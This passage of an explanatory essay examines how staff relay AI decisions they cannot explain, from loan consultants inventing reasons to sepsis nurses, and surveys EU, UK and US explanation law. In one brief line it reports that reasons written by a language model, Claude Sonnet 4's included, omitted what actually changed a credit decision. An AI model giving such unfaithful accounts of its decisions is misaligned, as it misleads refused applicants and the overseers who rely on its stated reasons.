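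Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much people already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who could solve a problem themselves were most accurate when they saw only the AI's solution. People who had no idea how to solve it did better with explanations, and a list of points for and against the answer made them less likely to accept a wrong one. A call-centre worker without medical training might gain more from an explanation than a doctor would, if it includes the reasons for doubt.

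An AI system's displayed confidence may influence staff more than its explanations do. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. When the system showed a high confidence score, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses. When the score was low, they took longer and agreed with the system less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found no effect of explanations, but found that people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone. A consultant who uses software that always expresses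 high confidence may therefore sound more certain in later meetings.

Clinicians sometimes seem to notice when AI advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that incorrect AI advice often made clinicians less accurate, but in two of the three studies that measured their confidence, it fell as well.

These experiments measured how confident people felt, but clinicians who feel too sure may still speak carefully to a patient. Reviewing AI in the treatment of digestive diseases for *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) found that researchers rarely evaluate how explanations affect communication with patients. Finding out what staff tell people about an AI alert would probably take a study like the German one, in which a researcher takes the patient's place.

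## What staff say when they cannot explain a decision, and how people respond

Researchers have heard some of what staff tell people about AI loan decisions. Mayer and colleagues studied a large German bank from January 2019 to January 2025. Mayer spent about 31 days observing loan consultants and spoke to 55 of them and to 15 customers. Her two co-authors were studying seed sorting at a biotechnology company and recruitment at a consumer goods firm. The three noticed that in each case, AI had taken over a decision that staff could not easily overrule but still had to explain to someone.

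### Reasons the customer cannot check

Before 2017, consultants at the bank could approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate, and when they refused one, they gave the customer their own reasons. One recalled telling people that a loan they could not afford would put them in a "downward spiral of debt". After the software took over the decision, consultants kept the screen turned away from the customer and still gave reasons in their own words. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*, which means hiding the AI's stated reasons and giving reasons drawn from one's own expertise.

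Consultants did this especially when the AI's decision puzzled them. Sometimes the page gave low income as the reason, even though the consultant could see that the customer earned more than average. The consultant might then blame a bad credit history, or say that inflation or the currency market had led to a new income threshold. One called this explanation "quite convenient" and asked, "How should the customer know?" The consultant added that you can always say the threshold protects the customer from taking on too much debt.

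When staff invent a threshold to explain a decision, it is harder for the customer to challenge than the reason it replaces. A customer who is told that his income is too low can produce his payslips, but he cannot look up the bank's thresholds. An invented threshold can also hide an error. If the page lists "low income" for someone with a high income, the bank may have the wrong figure on file, and that mismatch may be the only sign of the error that anyone in the meeting will see.

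The conversation about the "problematic credit history" went wrong in a similar way. When the customer said he had no debts, the consultant could have taken this as a sign that the stated reason was mistaken. Instead, the consultant insisted that the customer's credit file contained an entry he didn't know about. This may have been true, since people do have entries they have never seen, but it meant the customer could not dispute the claim from what he remembered about his finances. Only the file could have settled the question, and the customer stopped arguing.

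Mayer and colleagues do not say what the page showed that day, so the consultant may have been passing on the stated reason correctly. They show that masking was common at this bank and why consultants did it, but they do not count how many refusals came with an invented reason, so there is no rate to apply to other banks.

By 2025, the bank's managers had begun to see a problem. One worried that customers would feel the technology did everything, stop seeing value in branches and personal consultants, and move to a digital bank. The worry was about losing customers, not about telling them things that are untrue. Mayer and colleagues report no new rule about what consultants must say or show, and the consultants were still largely masking eight years after the tool arrived.

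### Seed sorters and recruiters

The biotechnology company develops new plant varieties and employs about 3,000 people. Its seed sorters used to judge seeds by hand and eye. Now a machine takes X-rays and other images of each seed, and a model sorts it immediately, so nobody can reverse the decision. The sorters still have to explain the results to supply chain managers, who decide which buyer gets which batch. Karačić observed this work for about 170 days and interviewed 15 sorters and eight managers.

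At first, the sorters masked too, by finding a visible defect in the rejected seeds and naming it as the reason. One admitted to mentioning colour or size "even if that was not the reason from the model". When a manager phoned to ask why a batch had lost so many seeds, the sorter hesitated, glanced at the AI's graph and said it was probably discoloration. Later that week, the manager complained in a team meeting that "color" was not enough to plan where to send the seed.

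The sorters began to study the machine's images alongside the seeds. They noticed recurring features and worked out what these might mean for a grower. Uneven chlorophyll, for example, can mean that seeds will germinate at different times. They ran small research projects to compare features in the images with results in the field, and started meeting the managers every week. Mayer and colleagues use the term *enhancing* for this combination of the AI's output with newly developed expertise.

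An enhanced explanation describes the seeds but may not describe the model. The sorters can check in a field whether seeds with uneven chlorophyll tend to produce late seedlings, but they cannot learn from this whether the model rejected the seeds for that reason. A manager choosing a country for the batch hardly needs to know the model's reason, but a refused borrower often does, because he wants to know what counted against him.

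The recruiters were in a weaker position than the sorters or the loan consultants. Senior managers at their firm, which has over 200,000 employees, thought they knew better than recruiters who would do well in the job. In 2018, the firm introduced an AI tool that scored candidates' personalities, and the recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters. Many welcomed the tool because senior managers found a score harder to dismiss than a recruiter's opinion. Van den Broek, who observed the department for about 180 days, heard one recruiter recommend a candidate by saying, "She has a super good AI score." This is *showcasing*, in which staff present the AI's output prominently and hide their own judgement. Another recruiter, looking at the traits the tool displayed, had "no clue why these traits were chosen".

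The scores impressed the senior managers until they tried to use them. One asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low, and the manager asked why and said such scores were hard to understand "without a reference point". The recruiters then spent four months working with the tool's developers on a new report that described each trait in words, compared the candidate with high-performing and low-performing employees, and suggested interview questions about the weak points. Mayer and colleagues call this *calibrating*, which means adjusting the AI's output itself to suit the person who will receive it.

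The recruiters chose the comparison groups but wanted the report to look free of human judgement. In the invented loan model, changing the reference applicant changed which reason came first. Choosing different comparison employees could likewise change which of a candidate's traits looked weak, and a senior manager would not know that a recruiter had chosen them.

| Practice | What staff do with the AI's output | What the listener may wrongly believe |
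|---|---|---|
| Masking (bank, and seed company at first) | Hide it and give reasons from their own expertise | The expert's reason decided the case |
| Showcasing (recruitment at first) | Present it prominently and hold back their own judgement | The staff understand how the score came about |
| Enhancing (seed company later) | Add new knowledge about what it indicates | The model used the same reasons |
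| Calibrating (recruitment later) | Have it redesigned to suit the listener | No human judgement shaped it |

### Why repeated contact changed the explanations

A bank customer applies for a loan once, or a few times over several years. One unconvinced customer told Mayer's team, "maybe I'll try it at [competitor bank]". A customer like this leaves politely, so the consultant has no reason to think the explanation failed. The supply chain manager who heard "discoloration" still had a batch of seed to place, and complained within days. The recruiters met the same senior managers repeatedly, and the firm judged them partly on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

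Mayer and colleagues conclude that staff improved their explanations where frequent contact let them learn what their clients needed. That is plausible, but the three workplaces also differed in other ways. The supply chain managers and senior managers were colleagues who could complain in a meeting, and they needed the explanation for their own work. The borrowers were outsiders who assumed that the consultant knew best. The sorters could also see the seeds themselves and heard from buyers how a batch had turned out. One said he sometimes disagreed with the machine but then heard from buyers that the seed was good. A bank can't find out in this way that a refusal was wrong, because the applicant doesn't get a loan to repay. Simply inviting refused customers back for a second meeting might therefore achieve little.

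Clients found the explanations more useful and convincing, but nobody tested whether they were more accurate. Some supply chain managers used the sorters' explanations to reject complaints from buyers. One described telling a buyer that the seed had been good and the buyer had not looked after it, "so we don't refund them". He may have been right, but the buyer was facing the same kind of confident expert as the bank's customers. In recruitment, a senior manager who doubted a candidate's motivation argued for hiring her anyway, partly because she had the highest AI score of all the candidates.

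### Nurses who phoned in an alert

Nurses at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina had to pass on AI alerts that came with no reasons. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a system they helped to build. It identifies emergency patients who may have or develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. Every hour, a model gives each adult patient a risk score, and anyone above 60% appears in red on a tablet. A specialist nurse watches the tablet and phones the patient's emergency doctor, who does not see the app, to report the risk category. The doctor then decides whether to treat.

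The hospital used phone calls because an earlier warning system had failed. That system showed pop-up messages on doctors' screens, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them.

The developers did not try to make the model explain its scores. They thought it was more important to prove that the model worked on local patients, because experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis and US rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause. A one-page fact sheet tells staff that the model gives no rationale for a high score. It also sets out the model's test results, what staff may use the model for, and where they should not use it without further checks, such as in intensive care.

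Doctors asked for reasons anyway. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the team, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The calls were also awkward because nurses were prompting doctors about the doctors' own patients. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins found that the nurses did much unseen work to manage this awkwardness, including choosing how to present the scores to doctors.

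The nurses found a solution that the designers had not planned. Before phoning the doctor, they read the patient's medical record so that they could answer the doctor's questions. Suppose a nurse says, "Sepsis Watch has flagged her as high risk, and her blood pressure has been falling since noon." Both statements are true, and the second gives the doctor a reason to examine her. The nurse would go wrong only by saying that the system flagged the patient *because* of her blood pressure, which the nurse can't know. The loan consultants also drew on their own expertise, but they used it to replace the AI's reasons, and their customers had no equivalent of a patient to examine.

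Even an accurate report of the alert could mislead. At the threshold for a red alert, the positive predictive value was 20%, so four out of five alerts at that level were false alarms. A nurse who took the 60% score to be the patient's chance of sepsis would have overestimated it threefold. Reporting only the category avoids that mistake, but a doctor who hears "high risk" may still not realize that the chance is one in five. Sendak and colleagues found signs that clinicians trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later. Emergency doctors often learn within hours whether a flagged patient has sepsis, feedback that a bank lacks.

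It is less clear how much the system helped patients. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, hospital managers said it had "dramatically improved" sepsis care. But the researchers who studied the nurses' work wondered whether the regular phone calls had kept sepsis in the doctors' minds, regardless of what the model contributed.

At some hospitals, an alert can lead to treatment without a doctor's decision in between. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Because of the flag, the nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids. A nurse given an instruction like that has less opportunity to ask the questions that Duke's doctors asked.

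### When nurses could not explain a cut in care

Nurses in Arkansas could not tell the disabled people they assessed why their hours of home care had changed. In 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set how many hours people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement to recommend the hours. Now they asked the assessment questions and the algorithm calculated the hours from the answers. In 2018, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the state had cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

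Several of the people affected sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new system, and a lower court struck the system down the following year. The courts ruled this way because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule, so the case did not establish that a nurse must be able to explain a cut. The dispute also revealed errors in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy.

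If a nurse had invented a reason for the cut, such as an improvement in the person's health, some people might have accepted it. Nobody can know how many, and the size of the cuts and the help of lawyers probably mattered more than anything the nurses said. But people who got no explanation were at least left wondering why, whereas the German bank's customers often went home with an answer that stopped them from asking.

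### What patients say they want

Patients may prefer to hear about an AI prediction from a health professional, but the professional may not feel able to explain it. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 US patients who were pregnant or had recently given birth, eight US health professionals, and AI developers. The patients and professionals saw a mock-up of a tool that predicts the risk of postpartum depression and recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. Most of the patients wanted a health professional to give them the result, but most of the professionals did not feel qualified to do so.

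The mock-up showed a risk of 32%. One professional imagined being a nurse who saw this figure and did not know whether to call the obstetrician, the social worker or the psychiatrist. A patient did not understand why the threshold was 30% and asked about "those people in the middle". Some patients feared that a high score would lead to a visit from child protective services. A professional who can't say who will see the score or what happens next would be unable to address that fear, although doing so requires no knowledge of how the model works.

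The patients also differed in how much they wanted to check the predictions. Some wanted to know how accurate the model was for them personally. Another said that if a prediction appeared in her patient portal, the website where she sees her records, "I'm thinking that it's accurate for me". She would trust the prediction because of where it appeared, even without an explanation.

A much larger survey found that people trust a doctor's recommendation less when AI is involved. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,185 US adults in summer 2024 to imagine six medical situations, such as a recommended lung biopsy. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator (a simple scoring formula), or a doctor with AI. Compared with a doctor using the calculator, the odds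 that people would trust the recommendation rather than distrust it were 35% higher for a doctor alone and 41% lower for a doctor with AI.

Their intentions did not follow the same pattern. People were not significantly more likely to say they would follow the doctor alone than the doctor with a calculator, and the odds were only 16% lower with AI. The doctor with a calculator was generally the preferred option, chosen by 46% to 54% of people in every situation except depression. Trust, intention and preference therefore gave different results for the same recommendations, and an organisation could report whichever one suited it.

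The survey's wording may have created some of the distrust, because participants were told that risk calculators "can easily explain" their predictions and that AI cannot always do so. The study compared sources of advice but did not test what happens when a doctor explains the AI's part well. People seem to worry more about whether the AI is right than about how it reached its answer. When participants wrote about their concerns in their own words, 8.5% of the answers about AI were mainly about accuracy and errors, and 1.8% were mainly about transparency.

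### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, announced in November 2026. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, a second was told how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and a third received no explanation.

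On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. These effects are sizeable, but the participants only imagined losing a case, and people who actually lose one may behave differently.

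The general explanation discouraged appeals nearly as much as the specific one, with a fall of 0.80 points against 0.93. Yet the losing side can hardly judge from a description of how an AI system works whether it made a mistake in their case. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, so a court's courteous explanation could increase trust whether the ruling is sound or mistaken.

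This fits two earlier experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in which people saw proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. The gap in perceived fairness narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret and when people had a hearing.

A fall in appeals is good only if the people who stop appealing have no case. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that contesting a decision helps to correct errors and respects the dignity of the person contesting it. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them by mistake, and a review corrects every mistaken refusal that a customer challenges. Any of those 100 customers who doesn't appeal is left with a mistaken refusal.

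| Explanation | Mistaken refusals challenged | Correct refusals challenged | All challenges | Mistakes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 300 | 70 |
| One that reassures everyone equally | 20 of 100 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 200 | 80 |
| One that helps people spot mistakes | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 150 | 40 |

Compared with giving no explanation, the reassuring explanation leaves 10 more people with a mistaken refusal, and the informative one leaves 30 fewer. Both reduce the number of challenges, so a bank that counted only complaints would think both had worked.

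Masking could have worse results than those in the middle row. The German consultants invented reasons particularly when the AI's decision made no sense to them, and mistaken refusals are probably more common among those decisions than among the rest. If so, the invented reasons most discouraged complaints from the customers with the best grounds to complain. The consultants may also have learned to prefer reasons that customers cannot check, whether or not they are true, because those reasons end meetings sooner. A customer can dispute a claim about his own income or debts, which prolongs the meeting, but a claim about a new threshold usually ends it.

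To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to include decisions they know are wrong and see who notices. The FCA did this in its credit experiments. A bank could do something similar by reviewing a random sample of its refusals, including those nobody challenged, and comparing the mistakes it found with the complaints it received. Courts do not seem to be doing much of this. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review that found the justice system measures how efficient its AI is but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

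## What the law requires to be explained, and by whom

Mayer and colleagues found no rule that required consultants at the German bank to pass on the AI's reasons, although the bank itself had legal duties to its customers. In the EU, the UK and the US, an organisation that refuses someone a loan, a job or a benefit often owes that person an explanation. Almost none of these duties falls on the member of staff who speaks to them.

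### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about what the processing means for them. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must provide this information. The right covers decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, which would normally include a loan refusal.

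It was long unclear how much information counts as meaningful. The EU's Court of Justice answered this on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency relied on trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, and a shop assistant relaying it would have had to tell her so despite the refusal.

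In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a better explanation, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The court that heard her challenge appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the exact intervals behind those values. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

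The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either one. The controller also can't refuse to explain the processing on the grounds that it is too complex.

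The phrase "actually applied" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A loan consultant who blames an invented income threshold is describing a principle the bank did not apply, however sensible it sounds. Similarly, if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the result it had sent her, as the Austrian court believed, the company had to explain how it reached the real one.

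The Court suggested that it could be enough to give people a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Meeting this standard therefore does not necessarily require anyone to look inside the model. In the invented loan example, the bank could write: "We used your income, your time in your job and your overdrafts. With two overdrafts instead of six, you would have got the loan." Somebody must be able to rerun the model with different figures, but the consultant only has to read out the result.

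The opening sentence of that letter matters as much as the counterfactual because the Court wants people to know which data were used. An applicant who hears only about overdrafts does not learn that the bank also used his income and employment. The Court left the national court to judge whether a counterfactual would be enough in CK's case, so a bank cannot assume that it always will be.

The ruling gives people little way to check whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had feared that without such a check, a controller could supply false information and nobody would notice. The Court of Justice addressed this concern only in part, by pointing out that people can verify their own data through the general right of access. A borrower who suspects that the bank has the wrong income on file should therefore ask for a copy of the data as well as an explanation. The Court did not endorse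 the expert's list of other people's scores.

If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or someone else's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A regulator or judge can therefore check an explanation that the recipient can't, but only after a complaint or a lawsuit. The ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found in CK's favour.

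The ruling concerned Dun & Bradstreet's duties, not the phone operator's. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. Shop staff who see only a refusal on their screen can therefore still name the agency that produced the score and tell customers they can ask it for an explanation.

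### Extra duties for lenders

The GDPR right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. If the German bank gave its consultants real power to overrule the AI, and they used it, customers might lose this right even though the AI still shaped most decisions.

EU lawmakers have closed much of this gap for consumer loans. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Member states must apply it through their national laws from 20 November 2026.

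Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to human intervention. This means the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, give the lender their own view, and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

Because the explanation is part of human intervention, an automated letter is probably not enough by itself. The lender must make a person available, though it can choose whom. A front-desk consultant with good written material could explain the decision, but a review would be pointless unless the reviewer had the power to change the result.

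The directive does not define the "risks" that the lender has to explain, but they can naturally be read to include the risk that the assessment is wrong. If so, a consultant who presents the software as infallible leaves out something the customer is entitled to hear, even if every reason on the screen is accurate.

Article 18(9) imposes another duty, which applies to every refusal, even if the consumer requests nothing. The lender must tell the consumer without delay that it has rejected the application and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender must also say so, and tell the consumer about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Any employee can truthfully say these things without knowing how the model works, but the German consultants wanted to avoid admitting them most of all. A bank could put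 them in a letter, but if a consultant says something different in the meeting, the customer may not know which to believe.

The directive also limits what the assessment can use, and staff who know the limits can spot some bad reasons. Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use sensitive data such as religion or health, treat social networks as an outside source of information, or rely on credit history alone. They must document their assessment procedures and the information they used. A lender should therefore always be able to tell staff which facts went into an assessment, but this duty does not require it to record how much each fact counted.

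### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision based on an AI system's output. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the current text. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer), not the provider that developed it, must explain what part the AI played and what the decision was mainly based on. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

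Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The list includes employment, education, access to essential services such as credit, and emergency patient triage. Much diagnostic software comes under medical device rules instead, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask for an explanation of its output.

The right in Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides it. A refused borrower will usually rely on the GDPR or the credit directive, so Article 86 is likely to matter more to someone like a job applicant. Suppose a recruiter sees a low AI score, interviews the applicant anyway and rejects her because she lacks a licence that the job requires. The recruiter can explain the decision fully without knowing how the model works: "The tool gave you a low score, which I considered, but I rejected you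 because of the licence." If the recruiter simply followed the score, the main elements of the decision are the factors that produced the score, and the employer will need the provider's help to explain them.

Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) noted in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) that Article 86 doesn't say precisely what the explanation should contain or what form it should take, and looked to GDPR case law for guidance. *Dun & Bradstreet* would be an obvious starting point, although the GDPR concerns the logic of the processing, while Article 86 concerns the elements of the decision, which may include a person's own reasons.

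It is harder to say whether anyone can use the Article 86 right today. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed much of the AI Act. For systems listed in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These sections define which systems are high-risk and set out most duties of providers and deployers. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Sozialministerium's manual for consumers gives the same date, but it was written before the Omnibus.

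Article 86 is hard to rely on now because it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Annex III is already in the statute book, so anyone can check whether it lists a hiring tool. But the classification rules exempt some listed systems that pose no significant risk, and nobody can apply those exemptions with confidence before the rules take effect.

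The other obstacle is the exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2). Under the amended text, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date in December 2027 only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Deployers count as operators, and every system in use today reached the market before that date. Read literally, the exemption removes all of these systems from Article 86 for now.

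*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the postponed requirements for high-risk systems. On that reading, Article 86 might still apply. However, the exemption refers to the whole regulation, not just the postponed chapter. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, by the law firm Reed Smith, does not list Article 86 among the provisions that started to apply on that date.

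Article 86 therefore seems to be formally in force but to have little or no practical effect before 2 December 2027. This is an inference from how the dates fit together, and a court could disagree.

Even after that date, the right will spread slowly. A recital to the Omnibus explains that once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, later units of the same type and model share its exemption as long as the design stays the same. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and owe rejected applicants no explanation under Article 86. The exemption's reach may depend heavily on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design, which the Omnibus does not settle. Deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

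### How much staff must know

The Omnibus also weakened the only duty in the AI Act that deals directly with what staff in general understand. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares the two versions. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and a new sentence adds that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

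The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that they made the change because of the burden on organisations, particularly smaller ones. The duty still covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, and extends to contractors who operate a system on an organisation's behalf. Reed Smith notes that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

A bank that gave its consultants no training would breach Article 4, but a short course would probably be enough to comply, even if no consultant could explain a refusal afterwards. Organisations must also take account of the context in which staff use the system and the people they use it on. This gives a conscientious bank a reason to train its consultants for meetings with refused customers as well as in how to operate the system.

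Credit law requires more. Article 33 of the Consumer Credit Directive obliges lenders to require staff to *possess* appropriate and up-to-date knowledge and competence in subjects that include granting credit and consumers' rights. Consultants should therefore know that a refused customer can ask for an explanation and a review. The article does not mention automated models. A regulator might argue that nobody can competently grant credit through an AI tool without knowing its basic limits, but that goes beyond the wording.

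None of this comes close to meeting the General Medical Council's conditions for delegated consent. In particular, neither Article 4 nor Article 33 requires employers to give staff access to someone who knows how the model works.

### UK: automated decisions and officials who follow advice

UK law distinguishes sharply between software that decides and software that advises. Huq (2026) describes the rules for both in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which has applied since 5 February 2026, covers significant decisions that involve personal data and rest solely on automated processing. The controller, such as a council or a bank, must give people information about such a decision and let them respond, ask for a human to step in, and challenge the result.

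"Information about the decision" could mean anything from a bare statement that software refused the application to a full list of reasons. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* when interpreting the phrase, but they don't have to follow it because the ruling came after the UK left the EU. If they follow it, a controller could meet the duty by listing the data it used and saying what change in that data would have led to a different decision.

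The safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. For example, they do not apply when a benefits officer receives a risk score, thinks about it and refuses a claim. This gives organisations some incentive to put a person between the software and the decision. But that person has to make a real difference to the decision, and a consultant makes none by clicking "make a decision" and reading out the result.

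For public bodies, an older principle partly fills the gap. They must ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, decided by the House of Lords in 1976. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools instead of carrying out an approved plan to replace them. The minister ordered it to go ahead with the plan because he doubted that it could choose pupils in time, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

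Huq argues that an official who acts on AI advice has to make similar inquiries. When the advice materially influences the decision, the authority should know the facts of the case and also ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must ask depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. For example, an official who refuses someone housing support largely because software rated them low priority should have some reason to think the ratings work for similar applicants.

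Courts enforce the *Tameside* duty leniently. An authority chooses its own inquiries, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. It is not enough that further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is adequate and argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly. Huq thinks the standard can work for AI, because information about a system's reliability may become essential to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on the system. Both are arguing about how courts should treat AI rather than describing past rulings.

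The *Tameside* duty requires an authority to find things out but not to explain them, and it does not apply to private lenders. Meeting it can still help staff give people better answers. An authority that obtained a fact sheet like the one for Sepsis Watch, with test results for its own software, would meet much of the duty as Huq describes it, and would have a true answer for a claimant who asked why anyone trusts the system. The authority would not need to see inside the model, because such results come from comparing the system's outputs with what happened.

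### US: specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

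The duty under Regulation B applies to every refusal, whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made it. Unlike EU law, it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. Lenders in the EU now also have to disclose that AI was involved, which Regulation B does not require.

Giving accurate reasons is the difficult part. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the regulation's wording and the purposes of the underlying legislation both require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model. A lender does not have to publish the model's workings or show them to its staff, but it needs a reliable way to establish the principal reasons for each refusal. Reasons written by a language model are not reliable enough, because they can leave out what changed the decision, as Claude Sonnet 4's did. Even with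 a sound attribution method, the lender has some choice over which reference applicant to use for comparison, and that choice can change which reasons come first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars on AI in 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying that its model is too complex to understand. It also warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that was not the real one. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew the circulars, along with many other guidance documents.

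The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, and the regulation has no exception for complex models. They no longer have the bureau's statement of how it would apply the rule to AI, and may reasonably expect less pressure from the bureau. Some states are adding their own rules. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and meeting the federal rules will not by itself show that an organisation has met Colorado's.

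### When the supplier has the evidence

These laws place their duties on controllers, lenders, deployers and public authorities. An organisation may have a consultant or a nurse give the explanation, but the duty stays with the organisation. It may also have someone better informed write the explanation instead of relying on what the person giving it knows.

The organisation may not know much about the model either. A bank that rents a credit model could receive only a score and a phrase such as "unstable financial situation". Under the GDPR, the complexity of the processing does not relieve the bank of its duty to explain, and presumably neither does getting the model from a supplier. The supplier's trade secrets do not automatically justify withholding an explanation, since a regulator or court can ask to see the information and decide how much to disclose.

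To help deployers in this position, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to explain it. But Article 13 has been postponed, so providers of systems listed in Annex III do not have to comply before 2 December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems will cover many of them after that. Lenders in the EU have owed explanations under the credit directive since November 2026. For at least a year, a bank can therefore have a legal duty to explain an assessment while its supplier has no duty under the AI Act to help.

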